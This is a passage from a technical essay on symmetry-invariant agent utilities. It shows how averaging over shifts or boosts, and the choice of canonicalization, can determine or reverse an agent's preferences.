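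A canonicalization rule can also choose a different pose of the same input for each decision, as in *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025). A designer could similarly use whichever pose has the highest utility, which turns every odd utility into its absolute value. The result is continuous if U is, but so is the result of using the pose with the lowest utility, which would reverse all the agent's preferences.

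### Shifts and boosts

Boosts, like shifts, have no uniform weighting that adds up to 1, so we cannot average over all of them, and averaging over a finite range does not remove an agent's preference for rest. If its utility is −u², where u is velocity, averaging over boosts between −L and L gives −u² − L²/3. The agent still prefers a velocity of 0 to one of 3 by 9 units, however large L is.

For some utilities the average converges as the range grows, but the limit depends on how the range grows. In the earlier example of two particles on a line, suppose the second is a distance d to the right of the first. Let U be d if the first particle is to the right of the origin and −d otherwise.

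| Range of shifts, as L grows | Average of U approaches | The agent wants the particles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to L | d | far apart |
| −L to 0 | −d | close together |
| −L to L | 0 | at any distance |

All three results are invariant, so choosing the range of an average can have the same effect as choosing a gauge.

Canonicalization handles shifts easily. Subtracting the average position from every point is continuous and takes almost no computation, and subtracting the average velocity handles boosts in the same way. This is why Puny and colleagues centre a cloud of points before they average over its poses. The designer still has to decide what to measure from, and for U = x1 that choice determines the agent's preferences.
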